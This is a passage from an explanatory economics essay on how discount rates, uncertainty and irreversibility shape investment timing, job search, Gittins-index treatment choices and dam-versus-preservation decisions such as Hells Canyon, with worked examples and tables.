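| 0% | 67% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 63% | 52% | 23% | 3% |
| 6% | 57% | 48% | 26% | 7% |
| 13% | 45% | 39% | 23% | 9% |
| 20% | 33% | 29% | 18% | 8% |
| 30% | 17% | 14% | 9% | 4% |

The errors are standard deviations. When companies have nothing to learn, investment falls steadily as the rate rises, as textbooks predict. In the other columns, investment starts at zero because waiting loses nothing at a zero rate, so any company in doubt waits for more information. Once the rate is above zero, delay reduces the value of the project, and the most confident companies build first because they have the least to learn. As the rate rises further, more companies find that the plant no longer covers its cost, or covers it by too little to justify the risk, and investment falls.

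The turning point is about 1.5% with the noisy trial, 6% with the clearer one and 13% with the perfect one. Chetty proves that there is always exactly one turning point, and that better information raises it as long as the bad outcome is bad enough. He therefore expects a rate rise to be most likely to stimulate investment where companies have most to learn, such as in start-ups and small high-tech businesses. Gutiérrez said something similar about high-tech firms, but his argument, unlike Chetty's, requires their sales to grow faster when rates rise.

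A natural objection is that real investment does not vanish when interest rates are near zero. Chetty answers that much investment, such as replacing worn-out machines, involves no learning, and that waiting usually has other costs, such as research spending or profits lost to rivals. Both keep investment above zero at a zero rate. If the other costs are small compared with what the firm could gain by waiting, investment still rises at first as the rate increases from zero.

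Competition is a more serious difficulty. If rivals can copy a successful drug after one period, the price falls over time and even a very confident company may invest immediately. Chetty shows that the bend survives if payoffs are uncertain enough that companies that wait can still expect a healthy profit in the second period. It disappears if the trial is perfect and enough companies run it, because all the companies with good drugs then build in the second period and drive the price down to cost. Waiting is then worth nothing, and the interest rate affects investment only through the cost of capital.

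The tendency of lower rates to reduce investment also weakens over time. Companies learn less from each additional period of waiting, so many that delay because of a rate cut build a little later. A permanent cut can reduce investment this year and still raise the total over several years. Low rates can also reduce current spending by making cheaper, slower construction methods more attractive to companies that can choose between them.

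The right to build, however, is worth more at a lower rate in every version of the basic model, because a lower rate raises both V(now) and V(wait). In Chetty's interpretation, low rates lead companies to invest in information instead of buildings, which eventually raises their profits. A rate cut may still create fewer construction jobs than a government hoped.

### Waiting for a better interest rate

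In Chetty's model, the firm learns about demand. *Waiting to Invest* (Ingersoll and Ross, 1992) studies a firm that waits only to learn about interest rates, as in the example of Siddiqui's factory with a guaranteed income. The simplest project in the paper costs a fixed amount and pays one dollar on a known date. Because interest rates may fall, investing in almost any project now has to be compared with investing in the same project later.

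They also concluded that a fall in interest rates does not necessarily raise investment, because investment depends on how uncertain rates are as well as on their level. A new example shows how this can happen. A project costs 100 and earns a guaranteed 5.5 a year forever. At a steady rate of 5%, the project is worth 110, and the firm should invest now for a gain of 10, because waiting a year would reduce the gain to 9.5. Now suppose the rate drops to 4% this year, with an equal chance that it will be 2% or 6% from next year on. The gain from investing now rises to 81.6, but waiting is worth 84.1, because the firm can then invest only if the rate falls to 2%. The firm therefore delays the project even though the rate has fallen.

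The size of this effect depends on when the cash arrives. Boyle and Guthrie, in *Cashflow Immediacy and the Value of Investment Timing*, pointed out that Ingersoll and Ross had compared short and long projects without keeping their net present values equal, so the longer projects were already less attractive. Boyle and Guthrie kept net present value equal and found that, under two assumptions about interest rates, the right to delay is always worth more for the project whose cash arrives later.

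Suppose two projects each cost 100 and are worth 102 today. One pays 107.1 after one year and the other pays 253 after twenty years. The interest rate is 5% this year and is equally likely to be 3% or 7% from next year on. Starting either project now is worth 2.0. Waiting a year is worth slightly less for the short project, 1.9, but 19.1 for the long one. The long project will be worth 140 if the rate falls and only 65 if it rises, in which case the firm won't start it.

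Boyle and Guthrie split the value of waiting into two parts. The first is the value of committing today to start next year whatever happens, which is 2.6 for the long project. The second is the value of being able to cancel that commitment, which is 16.5 for the same project. In the example, the right to cancel is worth nothing for the short project, because it is profitable even at 7%.

They assume that short-term and long-term rates move in the same direction and that investors do not expect rates to rise. If short rates go up while long rates go down, the right to delay may be worth more for the project with early cash. If rates are likely to rise strongly, the long project's advantage shrinks, but firms then have little reason to delay either project. In *Investment Hysteresis Under Stochastic Interest Rates* (Dias and Shackleton, 2005), firms can also abandon projects. Even small unrecoverable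 costs then create a wide range of rates at which firms neither invest nor abandon.

### Evidence that uncertainty delays investment

Researchers have tested the effect of uncertainty much more often than the effect of the discount rate. They can compare firms in stable and unstable markets in the same year, but the interest rate is largely the same for all of them.

Some evidence that investment is hard to reverse comes from resale prices. Chirinko and Schaller (2008), in *The Irreversibility Premium*, cite a study of the depressed American aerospace industry in which used equipment sold for an average of 30% of its replacement cost, net of depreciation. A Swedish study of metalworking machinery found about 50%.

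Their own estimate uses a panel of firms from 1980 to 2001. A firm that invests this year instead of next gives up money and gains output a year earlier, so the timing of its spending reveals the discount rate it uses. Chirinko and Schaller compared this implied rate, adjusted for risk, between firms likely to be constrained by irreversibility and all other firms. They call the difference the irreversibility premium.

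| Type of firm | Estimated premium (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Low depreciation, so unwanted equipment lasts | 2.2 |
| Few buyers for used equipment | 5.1 |
| Recent bad news for the whole industry | 5.5 |
| Very uncertain demand | 7.3 |
| Low depreciation and very uncertain costs | 9.2 |
| Few buyers and very uncertain demand | 10.8 |
| Low depreciation and recent bad news for the industry | 12.6 |

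These differences are large. A firm that borrows at 6% and adds a premium of 7.3 points acts as if its discount rate were more than 13%. The ranking fits the theory, because the premium is highest where a firm is most likely to regret a purchase and least able to resell it. But the estimates depend on Chirinko and Schaller's equation for a firm's spending, and firms differ in ways they do not measure. A higher premium also does not necessarily mean that a firm holds less capital. Irreversibility makes a firm slower to buy equipment but also leaves it with too much in a slump, so its average stock can be higher or lower.

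In *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (2014), Kellogg studied a narrower decision, whether to drill an oil well in Texas. Drilling is irreversible, and the prices of options on oil futures show how much traders expect the oil price to move. Kellogg used this expected volatility in a model of the best time to drill. Firms' drilling responded to changes in volatility about as much as was optimal in the model, and a firm that ignored volatility would have lost a significant amount of money. Expected volatility from option prices also explained drilling better than measures based on past prices. Kellogg studied fields with a single operator, so firms could not have been waiting for a neighbour's well to reveal what lay underground.

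This is unusually good support because it compares both the size and the direction of the response with the theory. Bulan, Mayer and Somerville, in *Irreversible Investment, Real Options, and Competition*, found that property developers also waited longer when prices were more uncertain, and that competition weakened this effect. Real options theory explains why competition matters, since a developer who may lose the opportunity to a rival gains less by waiting. A simple dislike of risk would not explain it.

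Copper mining is an exception to this pattern. Slade (2018) estimated when firms decided to go ahead with copper mines and at what prices, and found that greater uncertainty encouraged investment and lowered the price threshold for many of the mines.

Moel and Tufano (2002), in *When Are Real Options Exercised?*, studied decisions to close and reopen 285 developed gold mines in North America from 1988 to 1997. They found the real options model useful for describing these decisions, but also found that managerial factors specific to each firm, which the model leaves out, affected closures.

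### Evidence on interest rates

These results provide little evidence about the effect of patience, because a firm may wait longer when prices are volatile whether a lower discount rate would speed up or delay its investment. Fewer studies examine changes in the interest rate, and most of them cover particular industries.

The closest test of whether investment can rise with interest rates comes from housing. Capozza and Li (2001), in *Residential Investment and Interest Rates*, model a developer who chooses how much to build on a plot. Like the landowner in Lange and Teulings's model, this developer may do better to wait and build something larger than to put up a small building now. A rise in interest rates can then speed up construction if growth or uncertainty is high. Using data on residential investment in the 1980s, they found that between 25% and 50% of their sample was in the region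 where investment rises with interest rates.

Chetty describes a study in which Capozza and Li estimated how building permits responded to interest rates in each American metropolitan area between 1981 and 1989. When rates rose, permits fell most where house prices were steady, and the response was most positive in the riskiest areas. Chetty predicts this pattern because developers in risky areas have the most to learn by waiting. However, cities with volatile prices also differ from others in other ways, and a single decade contains only a few large swings in interest rates.

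Chetty reports that Moel and Tufano found firms more likely to keep gold mines open when interest rates were high. As he says, this is evidence that rates affect timing, but it doesn't show that option value is the reason. Closing a mine means paying a large cost now to avoid losses later, and a high interest rate reduces the present value of avoiding those losses, so a firm that ignored option value would respond in the same way.

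Chetty also cites Hellmann and Puri's study of Silicon Valley start-ups, which took an average of 2.6 years to bring a product to market. Those funded by venture capitalists, who demand very high returns, got there much faster, and Hellmann and Puri's tests suggested that this was not just because venture capitalists picked different firms. This fits the idea that firms wait less when their investors demand higher returns. But venture capitalists also sit on boards and push for growth, so the return they demand may not be the cause. Chetty also cites Jovanovic and Rousseau, who found a backward-bending relation between interest rates and the timing of stock market listings in the United States over the twentieth century, although they did not explicitly address the possibility that listings and interest rates influence each other.

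The evidence is less clear for investment as a whole. Chetty notes that several studies found little or no effect of interest rates on total investment. His model could explain this, since firms on the two sides of the turning point would offset each other, but there are other possible explanations. For example, when business is good, firms borrow more to invest, which pushes up interest rates. High rates and high investment can therefore appear together even if higher rates discourage every firm from investing. *Interest Rates and Investment Redux* (Gilchrist, Natalucci and Zakrajšek, 2007) tried to avoid this problem by matching the yields on individual companies' bonds to their accounts, which gives each firm its own cost of borrowing. Chetty also mentions American studies in which a higher cost of capital reduced investment much more in the long run than in the short run. That agrees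 with his model, but the same thing would happen if firms simply took time to change their plans.

Chetty suggests sharper tests. A tax rule that lets firms write off equipment faster makes a plant cheaper without changing the reward for waiting, so it should always raise investment. A tax on income from capital can change both, so it could raise or lower investment. He also expects firms that see a rate rise coming to invest sooner, because they can finance the investment before the rate goes up.

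### The discount rates that companies use

Almost all these studies assume that when market interest rates change, firms change the rates they use to judge projects. Fukui, Gormsen and Huber checked this assumption in *Sticky Discount Rates* by collecting the discount rates that managers of 1,600 listed firms mentioned in conference calls with investors. In 2014 the software company Intuit put its cost of capital at 9 to 9.5% but required a return of 15% on new projects. In 2015 the packaging company Ball said its discount rate had been 9% for a long time, even though its cost of capital had fallen below 6%.

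Like Ball, most firms are slow to change their discount rates. Only 15% had changed theirs after a year and a half, and only 40% after five years. In the textbook account, a one-point change in the real cost of capital (the cost after inflation) changes the discount rate by one point. Fukui and colleagues estimate a change of about a quarter of a point within the first year and a half, statistically hard to distinguish from zero, and about 0.64 points over longer periods. Discount rates adjusted just as slowly when the cost of capital moved a lot.

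Firms may have some sensible reasons to keep their discount rate fixed. A fixed rate is simple, makes it harder for managers to argue for their favourite projects, and avoids constant revisions to a cost of capital that is difficult to estimate. Fukui and colleagues calculate that a fixed rate costs a firm about 5% of its value, in a model where the best policy is to track the cost of capital.

Firms that require a return well above their cost of capital might also be making a rough allowance for the option to wait. Chetty mentions surveys in which the chief executives of large American companies reported hurdle rates two to three times their cost of capital, and McDonald argued that such rules of thumb can come close to the right answer. But the right hurdle rate changes with interest rates. If the discount rate fell from 8% to 2% and a firm with the trendless project of the standard model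 kept the cash-flow trigger that was right at 8%, it would wait until the project was worth more than six times its cost, although 2.6 times would be enough. An economist who saw only that the firm was turning down very profitable projects at low interest rates might think it was carefully valuing the option to wait, when it had just not updated its trigger.

Because firms are slow to change their discount rates, it is hard to test any theory about patience using market interest rates. If a rate cut has no effect on a firm's investment, the cut's cost-of-capital and timing effects may have cancelled out, as in Chetty's model, or the firm may not have changed its discount rate. Only in the second case would investment jump when the firm finally revised its rate.

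Inflation helps isolate the effect of a firm's own discount rate on investment. If a firm keeps its discount rate at 9% while expected inflation rises from 2% to 3%, its real discount rate falls from about 7% to 6%, so it becomes more patient without deciding to. Fukui and colleagues found that when expected inflation rose, firms with slow-moving discount rates invested more than other firms. They found no significant effect among firms in this group that had changed their rate. The main estimate is imprecise, with a standard error about half its size, but the study comes closer than most to measuring how a change in a firm's own discount rate affects investment.

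For these companies, a lower real discount rate meant more investment now, as in the textbooks and above the turning point in Chetty's model. This is consistent with his model as a whole, because large listed firms that require returns of 9% or 15% may well be above their turning point. The start-ups he thought most likely to respond the other way are missing from the sample because they don't hold conference calls with investors.

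## A job seeker deciding which offer to accept

A worker deciding whether to turn down a job in the hope of a better one faces much the same choice as a firm deciding whether to delay a project, except that taking a job usually costs nothing up front. McCall (1970) modelled this choice in *Economics of Information and Job Search*. In the version economists now teach, a lower discount rate always makes the worker hold out for a higher wage.

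### The lowest acceptable wage

In QuantEcon's online lecture *Job Search I*, an unemployed worker receives one wage offer each period. The worker knows how likely each wage is, but not which wage will come next. The worker can accept the offer and earn that wage forever, or reject it and live on unemployment pay until the next offer.

The best plan is to accept any wage at or above some level w\* and reject the rest. Economists call w\* the reservation wage, and it is the trigger in this problem. To find it, suppose that the worker receives an offer of exactly w\*, so that accepting and rejecting are equally good. Rejecting it costs w\* − z this period, where z is unemployment pay. If the next offer is better, the worker gains the difference in every period from then on. If it is worse, the worker can keep searching, which is worth as much as a job at w\*, and so loses nothing more. An extra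 1 per period forever, starting next period, is worth γ/(1 − γ) today. The two sides are therefore equal when

w\* − z = γ/(1 − γ) × (expected improvement)

The expected improvement is the average amount by which the next offer exceeds w\*, counting worse offers as zero. The lecture notes *Labor Market Search* (2014) give the rule in this form. McCall began without discounting, with a worker who searches until the cost of one more offer equals its expected gain. He then added a discount factor and jobs of uncertain length.

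Suppose that wages are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that there is no unemployment pay. The chance of a better offer is 1 − w\*, and a better offer is on average halfway between w\* and 1, so the expected improvement is (1 − w\*)²/2. The solution is

w\* = [1 − √(1 − γ²)]/γ

The table also shows the waiting premium for a worker who has an offer of 0.5.

| Discount factor | Discount rate | Lowest acceptable wage | Average number of offers before accepting one | Waiting premium on an offer of 0.5 |
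|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.27 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 0.63 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.95 | 5.3% | 0.72 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 0.87 | 7.6 | 36.8 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, a job paying 0.5 per period forever is worth 5 today, while rejecting it is worth 6.3. The trigger wage, the option value and the waiting premium all rise as the job seeker becomes more patient. The widget factory's waiting premium rose and then fell as the discount rate changed, but a job seeker's premium on a given offer never falls as the rate drops.

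Mistakes about the job market also do more harm to patient workers. McCall showed that workers who overestimate the wages they can get stay unemployed for too long. Suppose the worker in the table believes the highest wage is 1 when it is actually 0.8. At a discount factor of 0.9, the worker needs 4.6 offers on average to find an acceptable one, compared with 2.7 for a worker who knows the truth. At a factor of 0.99, the worker waits for a wage of 0.87, which no job pays, and so never accepts one. McCall's last model avoids this because the worker revises the estimate after each offer.

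### Why the answer is clear for a job and not for a factory

Rejecting an offer costs one period's wage, whatever the discount rate. The gain is a higher wage in every later period, so it is worth more at a lower discount rate. This holds for any spread of wages.

The factory owner also loses one year's income by waiting, but the owner's gain from waiting shrinks as the discount rate falls. The worker, like Bernanke's investors choosing between two kinds of machine, compares one lasting income with another, so a lower rate doesn't make the current offer more attractive than the alternative.

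Adding an up-front cost to the job brings back the factory's problem. Suppose that each job requires the worker to move house, at a cost K that the worker cannot recover. The lowest acceptable wage is then

w\* = (1 − γ)K + γ/(1 − γ) × (expected improvement)

The first term, the yearly cost of the move, falls as the worker becomes more patient, while the multiplier in the second term rises. If moving costs 2, or two years' pay at the best wage, the lowest acceptable wage is 1.00 at a discount factor of 0.5, 0.65 at 0.8, 0.74 at 0.95 and 0.87 at 0.99. At 0.5, even the best job only just covers the cost of the move. Up to a factor of about 0.8, more patience lowers the acceptable wage because it makes the move easier to justify. Beyond that, more patience raises it, as in the basic model.

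How much patience matters also depends on how long jobs last. If every job has a 10% chance of ending each year, after which the worker searches again, a job lasts ten years on average. The lowest acceptable wage is then 0.53 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.63 at 0.99, and it never goes above 0.64, however patient the worker is. Patience still raises it, but much less than in the table.

The model also assumes that taking a job ends the search. A worker who could look for jobs equally well while employed would accept anything that paid more than unemployment, whatever the discount rate.

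### Choosing between a known option and an untried one

The job seeker knows the wage before accepting, but people often learn what an option is worth only by trying it. For example, a doctor may have one treatment with a known success rate and a new one that nobody has tried. The next patient may do worse on the new treatment, but the doctor will learn something about how to treat later patients. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines.

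John Gittins and David Jones solved the problem of choosing among uncertain options in 1974. Their method gives each option a number, now called the Gittins index, and the best plan is always to choose the option with the highest index. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) describes the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

A puzzle by the economist Martin Weitzman shows how to choose which option to explore first. One closed box costs 1 to open and is equally likely to contain 14 or nothing. A second also costs 1 and has a one-in-five chance of containing 18, and is otherwise empty. A third box, already open, contains 10. The player can open as many boxes as they like but keep only one prize. A closed box's index is the prize the player would already need to hold for opening the box to be just worth its cost. This is 12 for the first box, because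 half of 14 − 12 is 1, and 13 for the second, because a fifth of 18 − 13 is 1. The player should therefore open the second box first, although its average prize is only 3.6 and the first box's is 7. The best plan is worth 11.4 on average, after opening costs, compared with 11.3 if the player starts with the first box. McCall's rule for accepting a job, without discounting, uses the same equation, with the lowest acceptable wage in place of the index.

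For an option that can be tried again and again, the index is a guaranteed payoff per period. It is the payoff at which an agent would be indifferent between taking it forever and trying the unknown option, with the right to switch to the guaranteed payoff at any time. Suppose that a new treatment's success rate could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability (a uniform prior). Its chance of success on the first patient is one half, and after one success the chance for the next patient rises to two thirds. Suppose that the doctor tries it once, keeps it forever if it succeeds and otherwise goes back to a known treatment with success rate λ. This is as good as using the known treatment throughout when

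λ = (1 − γ) × ½ + γ × (½ × ⅔ + ½ × λ)

At γ = 0.9, λ is 0.64. The true index is higher, at 0.70, because the doctor can also drop the new treatment after later failures or try it again after an early failure.

*Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials* (Katehakis and Derman, 1985) calculates the index for discount factors up to 0.9, and *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) gives values for 0.99. The table shows their results as a success rate per patient.

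| Discount factor | Untried treatment | After one failure | After four successes and four failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.559 | 0.376 | 0.516 |
| 0.75 | 0.621 | 0.426 | 0.536 |
| 0.9 | 0.703 | 0.500 | 0.568 |
| 0.99 | 0.870 | 0.701 | 0.670 |
| Chance of success on next patient | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.500 |

A very impatient doctor would choose the treatment with the best chance of curing the next patient. At a discount factor γ of 0.99, the doctor should prefer an untried treatment to one known to work 86% of the time. Even after the new treatment has failed once, the doctor should prefer it to one known to work 70% of the time. The gap between a treatment's index and its expected success rate closes as evidence builds up. Katehakis and Derman point out that 1 − γ can also stand for the chance that the trial ends after each patient. When γ is 0.99, the trial continues for about 100 more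 patients on average, all of whom could benefit from what the doctor learns.

The index never falls as γ rises, so the direction is as clear as in the job search. An agent keeps trying an option only while its prospects are at least as good as the index, so the later trials are on average worth at least that much, and patience gives them more weight. When γ is close to 1 and payoffs follow a bell curve, the index is close to the highest average payoff that is still plausible given the evidence (Russo 2019, *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*). *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* includes a proof that more uncertainty about an option's average payoff never lowers its index, much as volatility raises the value of the right to invest.

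The index does not require an irreversible choice. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014) explain in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation* that an option the agent leaves alone stays as it was, so the agent can always return to it. Patience therefore leads the doctor to try something new, but leads the job seeker to refuse an offer. In both cases, a patient agent gives up more today for a chance of something better later, either by acting or by waiting, depending on which brings the new information.

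The theorem doesn't apply if an option changes while the agent isn't using it. Villar and colleagues wrote in 2015 that nobody had yet used the method in a real clinical trial. In their simulations it gave more patients the better treatment, but it was much worse than an ordinary randomised trial at detecting a difference between treatments.

### Impatience in real job searches

In the basic search model, offers arrive without any effort by the worker. *Job Search and Impatience* (DellaVigna and Paserman, 2005) examines how impatience affects job seekers who, as in real life, have to write applications and attend interviews. An impatient person accepts a lower wage, which shortens unemployment, but also searches less, which lengthens it. Which effect is larger depends on the kind of impatience.

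One kind of impatience is the ordinary discounting used so far, which reduces the value of a payoff by the same percentage for each month of delay. The other is short-run impatience, or hyperbolic discounting, in which a person gives much less weight to everything after the present but is patient when comparing later dates. Someone like this plans to start searching seriously next month, then puts it off again when next month comes.

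In this new illustration, wages are again spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each period is a month. To have a probability s of getting an offer next month, a worker must make an effort now that costs 25s², so a 10% chance costs a quarter of a month's pay at the best wage. The first worker has a monthly discount factor of 0.995 and the second has one of 0.99. The third has the same discount factor as the first, but also gives only half weight to everything after the current month and wrongly expects to stop doing so next month.

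| Worker | Monthly chance of an offer | Lowest acceptable wage | Monthly chance of leaving unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 16.8% | 0.71 | 4.9% |
| Discounts more every month | 15.5% | 0.60 | 6.2% |
| Impatient in the short run | 8.4% | 0.70 | 2.5% |

The second worker finds a job sooner than the first, mainly by accepting lower wages, because the benefit of a better wage is spread over many years and a slightly higher monthly discount rate greatly reduces its value. The third worker searches half as hard, because the effort comes now and the reward comes later. But this worker is almost as choosy as the first, because both a job today and a better job later pay off mostly in the future. DellaVigna and Paserman show that, with ordinary discounting, impatience makes people leave unemployment sooner, as long as they are patient enough to begin with. At a monthly discount factor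 of 0.9, where a payoff a year away counts for only 28% of its full value, the exit rate in the illustration is lower than at 0.95.

They tested these predictions on two large American surveys that follow the same people for years, including the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth. They inferred impatience from behaviour such as smoking and not having a bank account, and compared it with how hard unemployed people searched, the lowest wage they would accept and how soon they found work. More impatient people searched less and left unemployment more slowly, but the lowest wage they would accept was no different. These results match the third worker in the table, not the second.

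So the basic model is right that a lower discount rate makes a job seeker hold out for more, but the people who stay unemployed longest are not necessarily the patient ones. The evidence is a correlation, however. Smokers and people without bank accounts may also differ from other job seekers in health, savings or appeal to employers, any of which could slow their job search.

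## A valley that can be dammed or preserved

Damming a valley is irreversible, but a government that leaves it alone can still build the dam later. Arrow and Fisher, and Henry, therefore argued for delaying such a project if the government expects to learn more. Patience strengthens their argument, much as it makes a job seeker hold out for a better wage. Economists who studied a canyon in Idaho and Oregon found that the discount rate also matters when no learning is involved. It can lead both very patient and very impatient governments to leave a valley alone.

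### A valley of unknown worth

Suppose a dam would bring in 60 this decade and 60 in the next, after costs. It would destroy a valley that is worth 50 to the public this decade. Next decade the valley will be worth either 10 or 90, with equal probability, depending on whether biologists find a useful plant there. The example ignores everything after the second decade.

A planner who replaces the valley's uncertain value with its average of 50 will conclude that the dam is worth 10 more than the valley in each decade, and will build it. A planner who waits a decade will know the valley's true value before choosing. If it is 10, the planner builds and gets 60, and if it is 90, the planner keeps the valley and gets 90, for an average of 75. Building now is therefore worth 60 + 60γ and waiting is worth 50 + 75γ, where γ is the weight on a payoff one decade ahead. Waiting loses 10 this decade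 and gains 15γ, so it is better if γ is above two thirds, which corresponds to a yearly discount rate below about 4.1%.

Averaging goes wrong here because it treats the planner as stuck with one choice whatever the news. If the government could remove the dam and restore the valley for free, it should build now, since it would collect 60 this decade and still get 75 on average in the next. It should also build now if no news were coming. An OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis likewise lists uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn as the three necessary elements.

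Henry called the extra reason for caution, which Arrow and Fisher also identified, the irreversibility effect.

### Quasi-option value and the waiting premium

The 15γ in the example is the valley's quasi-option value. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, separated it from the value of information in the planner's whole problem. Quasi-option value is the value of information to a planner who has already decided to preserve the valley for now. In the notation of Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, it is

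QOV = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0)

where Vˡ(0) is the value of preserving now and choosing later with the news, and Vᵖ(0) is the value of preserving now and choosing later without it. In the example these are 50 + 75γ and 50 + 60γ.

The waiting premium is the gain from being able to wait, compared with the better of building now and never building. It differs from the quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, asked how the quasi-option value relates to the option value in Dixit and Pindyck's textbook, and in 2000 he claimed that the two were equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in his proof. They split the waiting premium into the quasi-option value and a pure postponement value, which is what the planner would gain or lose by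 postponing the project without learning anything. For the valley, the pure postponement value is −10 at every discount rate, because a planner who is going to build anyway loses 10 by building a decade late.

| Yearly discount rate | Weight on next decade (γ) | Quasi-option value | Loss from delay | Waiting premium | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | 13.6 | 10 | 3.6 | Wait |
| 2% | 0.82 | 12.3 | 10 | 2.3 | Wait |
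| 4% | 0.68 | 10.1 | 10 | 0.1 | Wait |
| 6% | 0.56 | 8.4 | 10 | 0 | Build now |
| 8% | 0.46 | 6.9 | 10 | 0 | Build now |

At an 8% discount rate, the quasi-option value is 6.9 but the waiting premium is zero. A planner who preserved the valley would benefit from the news, but not by enough to justify preserving it. Traeger therefore warns that a positive quasi-option value justifies waiting only if it is larger than the loss from delay.

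The quasi-option value and the waiting premium are sometimes equal. In one of Traeger's examples, scaled up here, a project costs 100 and will be worth either 200 or nothing. Building now or building later without news gains nothing on average, so postponement itself costs nothing. Both measures are then 50γ.

The same split explains why the widget factory responded differently to the discount rate. When the rate falls from 10% to 8%, the factory's quasi-option value falls from 227 to 116 and its loss from delay rises from 55 to 82. At 5%, its quasi-option value is zero because even the poor factory is then worth its cost, whereas a dam worth 60 is still worse than a valley worth 90 at a low rate.

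More uncertainty about how much the valley will be worth raises the quasi-option value, just as volatility raises the value of a firm's right to invest. If the valley will be worth either 0 or 100, still averaging 50, the quasi-option value is 20γ, and the planner should wait at any yearly discount rate below about 7.2%. As in Bernanke's bad news principle, the whole increase comes from the case in which the dam would be a mistake. Lowering the valley's low value from 10 to 0 has no effect, because the planner would build in that case anyway.

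### When learning calls for less caution

In the example, the government either dams the valley or preserves it. Hanemann found that some of his conclusions change if the government can choose how much to develop. The irreversibility effect can then reverse, so that a planner who expects to learn should use up more of the resource than one who doesn't.

A water authority has two units of stored water, each worth 30 if used today. Next summer one of two towns, equally likely, will run dry and lose 100 unless it receives one unit. If the authority has to send the water before it knows which town will need it, it should save both units and send one to each town, which prevents the loss of 100. Saving only one unit would prevent a loss of 50 on average and earn 30 from the other, for a total of 80. If a reliable forecast will identify the town in time, one saved unit is enough, and the authority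 should use the other today, for a total of 130. Expecting to learn which town will run dry therefore leads the authority to use more water today, even though it can't get that water back.

The forecast raises the value of the first saved unit from 50 to 100 and lowers the value of the second from 50 to zero. Larry Epstein worked out the general condition in 1980, which is whether better information raises or lowers the value of saving a little more of the resource. When a dam must be built entirely or not at all, information can only favour preservation, because a government that has already built the dam has no later decision to improve.

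Another exception arises when preserving the resource also requires unrecoverable spending. Kolstad and Pindyck both studied climate policy as a problem of this kind, since greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time and a country that replaces its power plants cannot get the money back.

In a simple version, a government can spend 100 on clean power plants now or in ten years, when it will know whether climate change is harmless or severe. The two outcomes are equally likely. If climate change is severe, plants built now would prevent damage of 40 from this decade's emissions and 200 from later ones. If it is harmless, they would prevent none. Without discounting, building now is worth 120 − 100 = 20 on average. If the government waits, it will build only if climate change is severe, so waiting is worth (200 − 100)/2 = 50 on average. It should therefore wait, even though it can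 never undo the damage from this decade's emissions. If it could resell the plants for 100 after learning that climate change is harmless, building now would be worth 70, and it should build at once.

The result also depends on the damage from waiting. If this decade's emissions would cause more than 100 of damage in the severe case, the government should build now even though it cannot resell the plants. Uncertainty and irreversibility alone therefore do not determine whether a government should act on climate change early or late.

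### The Hells Canyon study

None of these examples allows for wild land becoming more valuable over time. The economist John Krutilla argued in 1967 that it does, because technology keeps making manufactured goods cheaper but cannot produce more wilderness. *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) applied this idea to Hells Canyon on the Snake River, where power companies wanted to build a hydroelectric dam.

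A dam's yearly benefit is the money it saves compared with the cheapest other source of the same power. This saving shrinks during the dam's life as more efficient power plants replace old ones, but the usual analysis kept it constant. Fisher and colleagues calculated that this overstated the dam's gross benefits by only 5 to 11%, but that correcting it cut the net benefits by about half, because the dam was only slightly cheaper than the alternative.

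The benefits of the canyon were likely to grow because more people wanted to visit wild places and each visitor would pay more as incomes rose. If visits grow by 10% a year and the amount people will pay for a given number of visits grows by 5%, the total benefit grows by about 15%. A benefit that grew that fast forever would have an infinite present value, because 15% is higher than any reasonable discount rate. Fisher and colleagues therefore assumed that the canyon would reach its capacity for visitors after 20 years and that growth in demand for visits would slow to the rate of population growth after 50 years.

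They then asked how large the canyon's benefits would have to be in the first year to match the present value of the dam.

| Discount rate | Present value of the dam | First-year benefit needed if willingness to pay grows 4% a year | If it grows 5% | If it grows 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $18.5 million | $109,000 | $70,000 | $40,000 |
| 9% | $13.8 million | $115,000 | $80,000 | $52,000 |
| 10% | $9.9 million | $110,000 | $81,000 | $56,000 |

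They estimated that preserving the canyon would bring $895,000 in benefits in the first year, $420,000 from fishing and the rest from hunting. The usual method would have compared this figure with the dam's yearly benefit of $2.9 million and favored the dam. After allowing for the two trends, preservation was the better choice if its first-year benefit was at least about $80,000, less than a tenth of the estimate.

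Raising the discount rate from 8% to 10% cuts the value of the dam almost in half, but it hardly changes the benefit needed to justify preserving the canyon, because it also reduces the value of future visits. At 5% growth, the benefit needed is slightly larger at the higher rate, so patience favours the canyon a little. The growth assumptions matter much more than the discount rate within this range. Fisher and colleagues had no systematic study of what visitors would pay, so they used prices for private fishing and hunting rights to value a day's fishing at $5 and a day's big-game hunting at $25. But the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of about ten to change the conclusion, and they count only fishing and hunting.

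The study also concluded that the government should build such a dam immediately or not at all, because the case for it weakens every year. In the first example, by contrast, the government waits and may build later. A low discount rate can favour preserving Hells Canyon even if nobody expects to learn anything, so the benefit of preservation here is not an option value.

### Why very patient and very impatient planners both preserve

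Porter (1982), in *The new approach to wilderness preservation through benefit-cost analysis*, examined how the discount rate affects a project of this kind. Gudding and Skonhoft (2008), in *Utbygging og miljøkostnader*, a Norwegian article, present his model in a form that is easy to work with. A dam costs C. It brings in D in the first year, and this income shrinks at a rate k. It also destroys a valley worth P in the first year, and this loss grows at a rate g. If the discount rate r is above g, the dam's net present value is

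D/(r + k) − P/(r − g) − C

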